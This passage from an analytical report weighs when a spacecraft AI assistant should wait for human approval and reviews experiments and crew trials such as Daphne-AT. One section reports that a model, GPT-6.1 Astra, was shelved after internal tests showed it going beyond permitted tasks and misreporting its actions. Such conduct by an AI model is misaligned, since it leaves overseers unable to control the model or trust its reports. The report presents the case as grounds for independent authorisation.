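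Waiting for approval at each step also adds up over a long procedure. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, using three arrangements for each automated step: the computer could wait for approval, give the operator a short time to veto the step, or act and then report. Inagaki recounts that the short veto period had the shortest expected completion time, while acting and then reporting put the least load on the operator. The computer was again following a known, written procedure.

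### How long a better answer is worth

Waiting for a human can quickly become worse than letting the assistant act, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fault threatens a ship, and the assistant can respond immediately with a 90 per cent chance of being right (a = 0.90). A human would be right 98 per cent of the time (h = 0.98), but only after a wait T. Irreversible harm could come at any moment, on average after a time M. A wrong action is as bad as harm that occurs during the wait.

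If the harm is equally likely in every minute, the chance that it has not come by time T is exp(−T/M). Waiting succeeds only if the harm holds off and the human is then right, so its chance of success is h × exp(−T/M). Acting immediately succeeds with probability a. The two are equal when:

T = M × ln(h/a) = M × ln(0.98/0.90) ≈ 0.085 × M

The break-even wait for a human's answer is therefore about 8.5 per cent of M. If the assistant were right only 70 per cent of the time, the break-even wait would be about 34 per cent of M.

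| Average time to irreversible harm (M) | Longest worthwhile wait if the assistant is right 90% of the time | Longest worthwhile wait if it is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 26 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 8.6 hours | 44 minutes | 2.9 hours |

With the more accurate assistant, a crew near Mars should wait out a 44-minute signal round trip to Earth only if M is more than about 8.6 hours. This assumes that people on Earth reply immediately. If engineers needed two hours to work on the problem, M would have to exceed about 32 hours. Better experts would hardly help, because the crew should wait no longer than 10.5 per cent of M even for a human who was never wrong.

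Much of this impatience comes from not knowing when the harm will occur. If the crew knew that a fault would do nothing for exactly 50 minutes and then destroy the ship, they could wait 44 minutes for Earth's answer and still have six minutes to carry it out. If the harm may come at any moment but takes 50 minutes on average, they should wait only 4.3 minutes. Many real faults fall between these cases. A battery runs down fairly predictably, whereas a cracked pipe may burst at any time. Software that could accurately predict how long a fault will take to cause harm might therefore be very useful, even if it could not choose a response.

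### A crew that may not answer

The calculation so far assumes that an answer will come after a known delay. Suppose instead that M is 50 minutes and that an astronaut who can answer takes two minutes on average. There is also a 5 per cent chance that nobody aboard can answer. The assistant is still right 90 per cent of the time and the human 98 per cent.

The assistant succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it acts immediately, and 89.5 per cent if it asks the crew and waits as long as it takes for an answer. If it asks, waits up to six minutes and then acts, the rate rises to 93.3 per cent. As in the California office, leaving the decision only to the assistant or only to the crew works less well.

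Silence gives the assistant a reason to take the decision back because it suggests that the crew may be unable to answer. An astronaut who is able to reply has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying silent for six minutes, so by then the odds are roughly even that nobody can answer. If the crew could certainly answer, the assistant would have no reason to take the decision back, because a reply would be as likely in the next minute as in the last. An assistant that knew the crew was asleep and would need longer to reply should treat the same silence as weaker evidence that nobody can answer.

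### What safing buys

Designers can often do more by slowing the damage than by speeding up the answer. If safing does no harm and makes irreversible damage ten times less likely in any given minute, M and the break-even wait both become ten times longer. For the 90 per cent accurate assistant, the break-even wait rises from 26 seconds to 4.3 minutes if M was originally 5 minutes, and from 4.3 to about 43 minutes if M was 50 minutes. A wait of 43 minutes is almost long enough for a signal to travel from Mars to Earth and back when the planets are farthest apart. At that distance, the crew could wait for Earth if the original M were more than about 52 minutes. Without safing, M would have to be more than about 8.6 hours.

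This favours the middle position, since the assistant (or simpler software) could put the ship in a safer state and leave the harder choice to people. But safing is rarely harmless. Shutting down a cooling loop, as happened on the space station during the false ammonia alarm of 2015, might start a second emergency on a less robust ship.

Suppose safing has a 5 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm, and otherwise cuts the original hazard to a tenth. The chance of success after a wait becomes 0.95 × h × exp(−T/10M), and the break-even wait falls from 85 per cent of the original M to about 34 per cent. If M is 50 minutes, the crew can wait 17 minutes instead of 43. Once the chance of harm from safing exceeds about 8 per cent, it outweighs the human's advantage in accuracy, and acting immediately is better than safing and waiting, however short the wait.

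Risky safing also makes little sense when a human can answer quickly. At the same 5 per cent risk, it is better than waiting only if the wait is longer than about 5.7 per cent of M, or just under three minutes if M is 50 minutes. An astronaut at the control panel can probably reply sooner than that.

### False alarms, unequal errors and shared mistakes

All these results assume that the alarm is real. Suppose instead that only half of alarms are real, and that waiting does no harm when the alarm is false. If the assistant and the human judge false alarms as accurately as real ones, the break-even wait rises from 8.5 to 18 per cent of M. If one alarm in five is real, it rises to 52 per cent. If fewer than about 8 per cent are real, the assistant should always wait. So an assistant connected to an oversensitive smoke detector should be slow to act alone, even if real fires spread quickly.

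*Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a more general test for whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It requires knowing how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the probability of a failure. Overall accuracy is not enough, because two assistants could both be right 90 per cent of the time while one misses fires and the other vents good air into space.

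One error may also be worse than the other. If a wrong action is three times as bad as late harm, the break-even wait rises to 29 per cent of M. If it is only a third as bad, the break-even wait falls to about 2.7 per cent. If a wrong action is at least ten times as bad, the assistant should never act before the human answers, because a 10 per cent chance of such an error is at least as bad as certain late harm. This might apply to a command that could kill the whole crew when the fault threatens only an experiment.

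Asking a person helps less if both the person and the assistant rely on the same broken sensor. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false reading will mislead them both, the assistant's chance of being right falls from 90 to 81 per cent, and the human's from 98 to about 88 per cent. The ratio between these chances stays the same, so the break-even wait does too, but the crew is much less likely to survive whether or not the assistant waits for the human. Agreement between the astronaut and the assistant should not reassure anyone, because the same false reading may have misled both.

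If the astronaut can check the fault another way, perhaps by feeling whether a pipe is cold, their accuracy stays at 98 per cent while the assistant's falls to 81. The break-even wait more than doubles, to 19 per cent of M, so a person with separate evidence is worth a longer wait than one who will read the same display.

The accuracies are the hardest numbers to estimate, especially for a fault that nobody has seen before. If the assistant's accuracy is equally likely to be 90 or 70 per cent, the calculation should use the average of 80 per cent, which gives a break-even wait of about 20 per cent of M. But an unfamiliar fault may confuse people too. If the assistant were right 70 per cent of the time and the human only 75 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile only up to about 7 per cent of M. If the human were less accurate than the assistant, no wait would be worthwhile. Supporters of strict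 procedure therefore need evidence not only that the assistant does poorly on new faults, but also that people would do better by enough to justify the delay.

The waiting time depends on an estimate of M. For known faults, engineers can make this estimate before flight and set a waiting time for each one, much as V1 is calculated before a take-off. For a new fault, the assistant may have to estimate M itself. If it wrongly concludes that the ship has five minutes left, it will also conclude that it should wait only 26 seconds for the crew. Designers could reduce that risk by having separate software estimate M, or by setting a minimum wait for any action the crew could not undo.

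## How well current AI systems judge unfamiliar failures

How long an assistant should wait for a human depends partly on how often it would be right on its own, which is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar faults. *AstroMind* (2026), which introduced a test of reasoning about spacecraft behaviour, points out that claims about language models in spacecraft operations were based on anecdote because the field had no standard way to check them.

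A few experiments have measured parts of the problem, mostly with uncrewed vehicles and with models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. They are better evidence of how an assistant can go wrong than of how often it would.

### Ten anomalies and a list of answers

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, tested three language models as onboard decision-makers in March 2026. They wrote ten scenarios about uncrewed missions, which ranged from underwater minesweepers to buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan. Each scenario gave the model a numerical description of an anomaly, the communication delay, the time available and a fixed set of actions. The model had to pick one, explain why and state its confidence.

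The researchers gave each model each scenario six times, three with randomness set low and three with it set higher, for a total of 180 answers. Taking the majority answer at the low setting, Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in eight of the ten scenarios, Qwen3-A22B in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five. With so few scenarios, Llama's 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 94 per cent. About 99 per cent of repeated answers agreed with the majority at the low setting and 96 per cent at the higher one, but a model can also give the same wrong answer consistently.

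The researchers also tested whether the three models agreed with each other more on distant missions, where acting alone matters most. They scored each mission as log₁₀(τ + 1)/5, capped at 1, where τ is the round-trip delay in seconds, so a 14-minute delay scores 0.585. The correlation between this score and the models' agreement was 0.143 (p = 0.693). If there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 69 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the models agree more when help is further away. Even if they did, their agreement would not show that they were right.

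The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that always picked the most cautious action, which scored zero. They concluded that the models add something beyond caution. But the zero also means that the most cautious action was wrong in all ten scenarios. On a crewed ship, that action would often be right, so a model that did well in this test might not be cautious enough for a crew.

Choosing from a list is also much easier than improvising. Whoever wrote the options had already worked out what the vehicle could do, identified the relevant numbers and included the right answer. Those steps were most of the work in responding to the space station's 2013 cooling failure, and they took people days. A test of improvisation would give a model the ship's telemetry and a description of its controls, let it propose any response, and run the proposal in a simulator. The March experiment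 is closer to a test of an assistant that selects from approved procedures.

### Confidence that does not track accuracy

An assistant that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could avoid some mistakes by asking the crew. In the March experiment, the models' average confidence was 84 per cent when they were right and 82 per cent when they were wrong, so telling them to consult someone whenever their confidence was low would have done little to separate good answers from bad ones. Their confidence was also too high overall, since their average accuracy was 63 per cent.

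Overconfidence of this kind would also make an assistant miscalculate how long to wait for a human's answer. Suppose the human would be right 98 per cent of the time and irreversible harm takes 50 minutes on average to occur. An assistant that believed it was right 83 per cent of the time would wait about 8 minutes. If its true accuracy was 63 per cent, it should wait about 22 minutes.

Because confidence was a poor guide, de Curtò and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote instead. A vote helps with random errors but not with errors the models share. In one scenario, the clocks on a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter had drifted. The right choice was to leave them alone, because correcting them would take eight minutes and use more observing time than it was worth. Two of the three models chose to correct the clocks, with 92 per cent confidence, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

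### A language model on the space station

The scenarios in that experiment existed only as text. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a language model that influenced real equipment in orbit. The task was to keep a single computer on the outside of the space station's Columbus module from overheating.

The computer had 16 processor cores. One ran ASTREA, and Mousist kept the other 15 busy with heavy calculations. A reinforcement learning controller, a program that learns by trial and error, sped up, slowed down or switched off those 15 cores to get as much work from them as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. The language model affected the cores only indirectly. It read summaries of the controller's performance and adjusted one number, which determined how much the controller experimented with new settings instead of keeping to ones that worked.

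In a laboratory on the ground, the language model adjusted a number about once an hour. Over 24 hours, the computer exceeded its temperature limit about 51 times on average, compared with 89 times when standard software adjusted the same number. Most of the improvement came in the first four hours, when the computer exceeded the limit 16 times with the language model and 39 times with the standard software.

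The first trial on the station, in September 2025, went worse. Mousist shortened the interval to 15 minutes because temperatures change much faster in orbit, where the station passes from sunlight into shadow and back every 90 minutes. The model took between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to reply, so its advice could arrive after conditions had changed. The advice sometimes led the controller to experiment when caution was needed. The computer exceeded its limit 82 times on average, compared with 66 times under the standard software.

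Mousist then lengthened the interval to 90 minutes to match the orbit. Because each orbit is much like the one before, advice based on one orbit still applied to the next. The count fell to 22, and the cores did more work.

The results varied a lot between runs, so the rise from 66 to 82 could easily be chance, though the fall to 22 is more convincing. Neither result is strong evidence about the model's judgement, because Mousist had already told the model which range of values suited each kind of result. A short conventional program could have applied the same rules, but he did not test one. ASTREA is better evidence that a language model can run on flight hardware and help with a slow, repetitive process.

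### Why onboard answers are slow

A language model generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece requires calculations with many or all of its parameters, the numbers set during training. Large models therefore need a lot of memory and fast processors. ASTREA's computer had 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and the language model could use only one processor core. Mousist chose a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in a version that stores each parameter in four bits and takes up about 0.8 gigabytes.

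Llama-3.3-70B, the most accurate model in the March experiment, has 70 billion parameters. Compressed in the same way, it would need 35 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of ASTREA's computer. The models in that experiment replied in about two seconds on average, but the researchers used them over the internet from a commercial data centre. The experiment did not show that a spacecraft's computer could match that speed.

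Wang (2025) notes in *Space AI* that spacecraft computers lag behind those on Earth because they have to tolerate radiation and run on limited power. A crewed ship would have more room and power than a small experiment attached to the station, and NASA's medical assistant already runs offline on a ground copy of a station computer. Mousist expects space-qualified AI processors to allow larger models and faster replies. ASTREA's delays are therefore a poor guide to how slow an assistant on a Mars ship would be, but designers cannot assume that the ship's computers will be able to run the best model on Earth.

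A slow reply also reduces an assistant's chance of success, because a fault keeps doing damage while the assistant works. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time but takes 250 seconds to answer. If irreversible harm could occur at any moment, and occurs after 50 minutes on average, the assistant's chance of success falls to about 83 per cent. If the average is 5 minutes, it falls to 39 per cent, and a less accurate assistant that answered in a few seconds could do far better.

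### A shifted weight under the sea

Of the recent experiments, the one in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) comes closest to testing a fault that nobody prepared for. It simulated an autonomous underwater vehicle, out of contact with its operators, in which a weight suddenly moved forward. The fault resembled one in a real vehicle whose battery had shifted.

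If the vehicle's centre of gravity moved by 5 millimetres, its nose became slightly heavy, but the elevator (a movable fin at the tail) could compensate, so the right decision was to continue. If it moved by 50 millimetres, the elevator could not hold the nose up and the vehicle would keep diving, so the right decision was to drop ballast and float to the surface. No sensor measured where the weight was. The language model received the symptom, recent telemetry and reference material on eight areas of physics and engineering, and had to rank possible causes and write a new set of mission commands.

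The researchers ran 480 trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three models small enough to run on a desktop graphics card. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause among its top three in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on how much reference material it had. The best small model, Nemotron, did so in 60 to 78 per cent, and the other two in 10 to 42 per cent. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75 per cent of trials with the fullest reference material, but in only 43 per cent with the least.

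Decisions followed a different pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each situation, with 30 trials behind each figure.

| Model | Small shift, cruising (continue) | Small shift, descending (continue) | Large shift, cruising (abort) | Large shift, descending (abort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
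| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 79 per cent. But when the large shift happened during a descent, it should have aborted and instead carried on in two-thirds of trials. A descending vehicle is supposed to point downwards, which partly hid the fault. Gemma aborted in every trial, which was right for the large shifts and wrong for the small ones.

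An average score would therefore be a bad way to choose an assistant, because a crew would also need to know which mistakes the assistant makes. Abandoning a mission unnecessarily is usually better than continuing a fatal dive. A good diagnosis also did not guarantee a good decision. Nemotron was the best of the small models at finding the cause, yet it almost always aborted for a fault the vehicle could have handled.

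The small models also misread evidence they had. Gemma often blamed the elevator for not following commands when the telemetry showed that it was. The model gpt-oss did more calculations than the others, but often only after it had already blamed the elevator. Halba and colleagues suggest having ordinary software make comparisons, such as between commands and telemetry, and give the model the results. They also want that software to put the vehicle into a safe state while the model works, since the small models typically took 45 seconds to about four minutes.

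The experiment covered a single kind of fault, and the researchers did not add false sensor readings or a second failure. An assistant for satellite power systems has a similar gap. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) reports that language models can locate some common types of fault about as well as experienced people, and proposes leaving extreme or intractable ones to senior experts. A crew on the way to Mars would most need help with the faults left to those experts, who are on Earth.

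### Following and checking a long procedure

Language models are also not fully reliable at following instructions, which is all that supporters of strict procedure might say an assistant needs to do. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures in which each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier results. On average, the models got the right answer to 63 per cent of five-step procedures but 20 per cent of 95-step ones. They did worse when a step depended on a result from several steps earlier, and some answered before finishing the steps.

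The models had no calculator or other tools. A conventional program would have made no mistakes, so the obvious remedy is to let one do the work. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) tested this idea with AI agents that call software tools to run procedures on telecommunications networks. Agents were slower and made more mistakes when they had to reason about each call than when engineers packaged the steps inside a tool. Every model eventually failed as the sequence of calls grew longer. This supports designs in which the language model helps find the right procedure and ordinary software carries it out.

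If no procedure exists, the assistant may have to draft one and check it. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 6,885 everyday procedures from wikiHow. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote plans from scratch that an AI judge considered free of critical errors 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced one step of a correct procedure with one from a different procedure, the model found the wrong step only 67 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the steps, it restored the original order for 63 per cent of procedures. For procedures with nine or more steps, the best result was 33 per cent.

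These scores probably understate the models' ability a little. Human reviewers judged only about four in five of a sample of the reference procedures correct, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable. Making cake flour is also very different from restarting a cooling loop. Still, the gap between writing and checking is worrying for a crew that wants the same model to do both. Smaller models did worse. Qwen3 8B restored the right order 40 per cent of the time and wrote acceptable plans 55 per cent of the time.

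Models do better when something checks their work and lets them try again. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents on planning space missions, using software to check whether each plan was feasible. The best agents matched or beat specialised planning programs on several types of task, partly because they used the feedback to correct themselves, but they struggled with some geometric and design problems. A crew assistant could check and correct its plans in the same way if the ship carried a good simulator.

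### Right half the time

The best AI models are improving much faster than these experiments can track. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time.

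*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

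A crew would need a model that succeeds far more than half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which give a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes. METR (2026) later re-estimated its horizons with a new set of tasks, so these exact values are out of date, but they illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

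METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. A simple form of that curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a k of about 0.8. On that curve, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only at tasks that take a person about half a minute. This estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates from two points, but the 99 per cent horizon is clearly a small fraction of the 50 per cent one.

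If failures needing urgent diagnosis occurred at the space station's average rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. If the crew's survival depended on the assistant each time, and its successes were independent, an assistant that was right half the time would have a 3 per cent chance of getting them through all five. The chance would rise to 33 per cent at 80 per cent reliability and 95 per cent at 99 per cent reliability. NASA's target for handling such failures is stricter, at 99.985 per cent.

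Supporters of judgement can point out that if the curve keeps its shape, the horizon grows at every success rate. A 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would imply a 99 per cent horizon of nearly nine minutes. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the 99 per cent horizon would reach eight hours in about 21 months, well before any crew leaves for Mars.

This extrapolation may be too optimistic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's time horizons also come from software tasks, where a model can often run its code, see that it fails and try again, whereas many actions on a spacecraft do not allow a second attempt.

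Progress has also been slower on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task resembles repairing a spacecraft, but an unfamiliar fault also has no known answer to check against, and the crew may not know for hours whether the assistant was right.

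Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments that a model has to work out as it plays, are more encouraging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is good evidence that the best models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar system, but the puzzles always respond to an action in the same way, and a failed attempt harms nobody. The difference between the scores also shows that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, so engineers would have to test the complete assistant.

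### A model that went beyond its instructions

A more capable assistant will not necessarily stay within its permissions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it was permitted to perform and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

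The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. A spacecraft crew would want both, because an assistant that stops at the first obstacle is little help in an emergency, and one that exceeds its limits to keep going may reconfigure a cooling loop without being asked.

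The tests did not involve spacecraft, and the news reports do not say how often the model overstepped. OpenAI also caught the problem before release. Still, the episode is a good reason not to rely on an assistant to judge the limits of its own authority. It also supports the separate authority layer and official record in the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), which discusses future AI agents on satellites, also describes independent authorisation as essential as agents do more of their own planning.

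### What a better model could fix

Better models and software will probably remove many of the failures in these experiments, including slow replies, steps in the wrong order and diagnoses that ignore the telemetry. Some already have simple remedies. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied AI agents that used a chemistry simulator to answer questions. When the agents had to look up results through a table of contents instead of receiving the whole report, they computed the right value about as often but used it less often in their answers. Telling the agents that the report was authoritative largely solved the problem.

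Other failures happen because the model lacks information that somebody has. The models that proposed correcting the probes' clocks had too little information about the drawbacks of doing so, and de Curtò and colleagues suggest letting them look up mission data. Engineers could load such data before launch if they realised the assistant would need it.

A better model cannot make up for a missing measurement. Suppose a jammed valve and a broken sensor would produce the same readings, and past experience suggests that the valve is to blame 60 per cent of the time. The best guess would then be right 60 per cent of the time, whether it came from a small model, a large one or a team of engineers. A good assistant would report only 60 per cent confidence that the valve was to blame and suggest a way to tell the two causes apart.

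The underwater vehicle's hidden fault might have been of this kind. The operators had ordered some of its downward angle during the descent, so a short period of level travel might have exposed the problem. On a spacecraft, a similar test might involve moving a valve. If no safe test exists, only a second, independent sensor could settle the question.

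## What happened when crews worked with an assistant

Tests of AI models alone leave out the crew. An astronaut has to notice the assistant's answer, decide whether to believe it and finish the repair before the fault does harm, so a correct answer can still go unused. A correct answer also adds little if the crew could have done just as well with a paper procedure.

The most thorough trials so far involved Daphne-AT, which a team at Texas A&M University built with NASA funding to help crews with life-support anomalies. In the laboratory, students resolved about 50% more faults with its help, but trained crews living in a NASA habitat got no clear benefit.

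### How Daphne-AT finds a procedure

Daphne-AT receives live readings from a life-support system and handles a fault in three steps:

1. It compares each reading, such as the concentration of oxygen or carbon dioxide, with its normal range, and alerts the crew if a reading falls outside it.
2. It compares the pattern of abnormal readings with the patterns that known faults produce, and suggests what may have gone wrong. Rising carbon dioxide and falling oxygen, for instance, could mean that the carbon dioxide scrubber has failed.
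3. It retrieves the procedure for that fault, and the crew carries out the steps.

The second and third steps depend on a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph with several hundred items and links, taken mainly from procedures that NASA already used in its simulated missions. The graph connects equipment to the anomalies that affect it, and the anomalies to the procedures that resolve them.

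Daphne-AT helps crews find the right procedure quickly. It recommends only procedures that people have already written, and it has no authority to carry them out.

Crews can also ask the assistant questions. In a podcast interview, project lead Daniel Selva said that early versions could answer only the kinds of question his team had programmed (TWiT, *This Week in Space 175 Transcript*, 2025). According to the transcript, a language model now handles questions, but most answers still come from the knowledge graph, which helps to limit made-up ones. Selva said his aim was to build a testbed for studying how people work with an AI, rather than the most advanced AI possible.

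The version of Daphne-AT used in the main trials could not take in anything the crew observed. Dutta, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, give the example of a clogged filter and a faulty sensor that produce the same readings. A person could find out which was the cause by looking at the filter, but had no way to tell Daphne-AT. The team set out to build a version that would prompt the astronaut to look and then revise its diagnosis.

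### Twelve students and ten faults

The team began with a pilot study of five people, who had two hours of training and then worked through four anomalies with the assistant and four without. They seemed to resolve more faults with the assistant and to find the work less demanding.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues describe a later, larger experiment with 12 graduate students (average age about 25). Each student faced five anomalies with the assistant and five without it, in separate sessions. They worked in a three-dimensional computer model of NASA's habitat and followed the habitat's real procedures. In the session without Daphne-AT, they had a manual of about ten pages that explained the equipment, typical faults and how to resolve them.

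The students also filled in questionnaires about their workload and their situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening around them). The table gives the averages and their standard errors, which measure how far each average might shift with a different group of students.

| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without Daphne-AT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 0.002 |
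| Workload score (lower is better) | 45.5 ± 6.7 | 66.0 ± 4.8 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness score (higher is better) | 5.19 ± 0.56 | 4.41 ± 0.71 | 0.052 |

The students resolved 82 per cent of the anomalies with the assistant and 54 per cent without it, and their workload score fell by almost a third. Texas A&M Engineering, the university's news service, says they also worked faster but gives no times. The gain in situational awareness just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the university reports no significant change.

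These are large effects. If the researchers used an ordinary paired t-test, a p-value of 0.002 with 12 people implies a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. On the same assumption, the true gain was probably between 0.6 and 2.2 anomalies out of five. So the assistant almost certainly helped these students, but the experiment was too small for a precise estimate of the gain.

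Selva says that Daphne-AT "pretty much always provided the right answer" in these trials, but the students still failed to resolve nearly one anomaly in five with its help. Some of their difficulty must have come after the diagnosis, perhaps in reading the procedure, finding the right part or finishing in time.

### Eight crews in NASA's habitat

HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, is a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. The crew members are engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals, and they take part in many NASA studies at once, including some on lack of sleep.

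*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022), an update to the 2021 report of the same title, sets out the schedule for the first mission, which ran from October to December 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The four then worked together on six more complex anomalies, again using the assistant for half. The researchers recorded how well the crew resolved each anomaly and how long it took.

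Eight crews took part. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the assistant did not significantly affect how long the crews took to resolve anomalies. Selva called the contrast with the laboratory one of the project's main surprises.

The university's account does not give the crews' times or the uncertainty around them, so "not significant" could mean that the times were nearly identical or that they varied too much to show a real difference. The result also covers only speed, so it would not show whether the crews made fewer mistakes with the assistant or found the work easier. However, Selva's own summary is that he did not see the same benefits in HERA as in the laboratory.

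### Why the benefit disappeared

Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience. The HERA crews had weeks to learn the equipment and the assistant, while the students had a couple of hours. This is plausible because someone who can already recognise a failed scrubber gains little from software that identifies it.

The reference documents also differed. In HERA, the crews working without Daphne-AT had a one-page emergency chart, modelled on those used in real space station operations. For each fault, the chart lists the pattern of readings, the cause and the procedure. It contains much the same information as the knowledge graph, and an astronaut can take it in at a glance, whereas the students in the laboratory had to search ten pages. Part of the benefit measured in the laboratory may therefore have come from comparing Daphne-AT with a document that was slower to use.

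Selva takes this possibility seriously. He currently hypothesises that an emergency chart is good enough for simple or recurring anomalies, "and perhaps even faster", and that an assistant would help more with complex or unknown ones. That would fit both results. It is also a problem for Daphne-AT, because its knowledge graph contains the known faults and their procedures. The version in the trials would have done little more than raise an alarm for a fault that nobody had entered.

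The tasks may have been too easy for the crews. Most of the anomalies came from NASA's existing simulation software and involved a single piece of life-support equipment failing. Selva's team added some cascading and simultaneous failures for realism, but he told Texas A&M Engineering that there were "only so many anomalies" to present. If the later anomalies resembled those from training, the crews may have relied on memory, with or without the assistant.

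A small sample is a weaker explanation, at least for the individual sessions. With 32 people each working both ways, an ordinary paired test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on the students' success rate. The group sessions involved only eight crews, so the same test would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation and could easily have missed a useful improvement in teamwork.

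The choice of measure could also have hidden a benefit, because the time to resolve an anomaly includes the physical work. Suppose a crew needs two minutes to find the cause with the chart or one minute with Daphne-AT, and then 15 minutes to carry out the procedure either way. The assistant halves the diagnosis time but shortens the total only from 17 minutes to 16. That minute might be valuable in an emergency where the right first step matters most, but in a trial with eight crews it would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between people.

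Finally, the HERA crews had only the tool's graphical display, because the team abandoned the natural-language interface for that campaign. Dutta and colleagues report that speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software also confused words that sound alike, such as "two" and "to", and crews turned out to need a way to talk to it while their hands were busy. The display alone may have offered less of an advantage over a printed chart.

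All these things changed between the laboratory and the habitat, so the results can't show which mattered most. A fairly cheap experiment could separate two of them by giving some students the one-page chart instead of the manual. If Daphne-AT then stopped helping, the document would be the main explanation, and if it still helped, training would look more likely. The HERA records might also contain a clue. If inexperience makes the assistant useful, it should have helped the crews more on their first anomalies than on their last.

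The safest reading for now is that a trained crew with a well-designed chart may do about as well as a crew with an assistant when a fault is on the list. This supports strict procedure, but only for the faults that procedures already cover. It leaves open whether an assistant helps with the faults that worry supporters of judgement.

### How much people trusted it

More than 70 per cent of the students considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) compares their scores on a standard trust questionnaire with those of 16 people from four of the HERA missions. The students averaged 30.7, while the HERA participants averaged 26.0 when working alone and 30.6 as a crew.

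The gap of 4.7 points between the students and the people working alone in HERA is weak evidence that professionals are more sceptical than students. Each of these averages has a standard error of about three points, so the gap could well be chance. Selva also reports no significant difference in trust between the laboratory and the habitat.

The higher score in the group sessions is also hard to interpret. People may have trusted the assistant more because colleagues were there to check it. However, in the first mission, at least, the group sessions came after the individual ones, so participants had also had longer to get used to the assistant.

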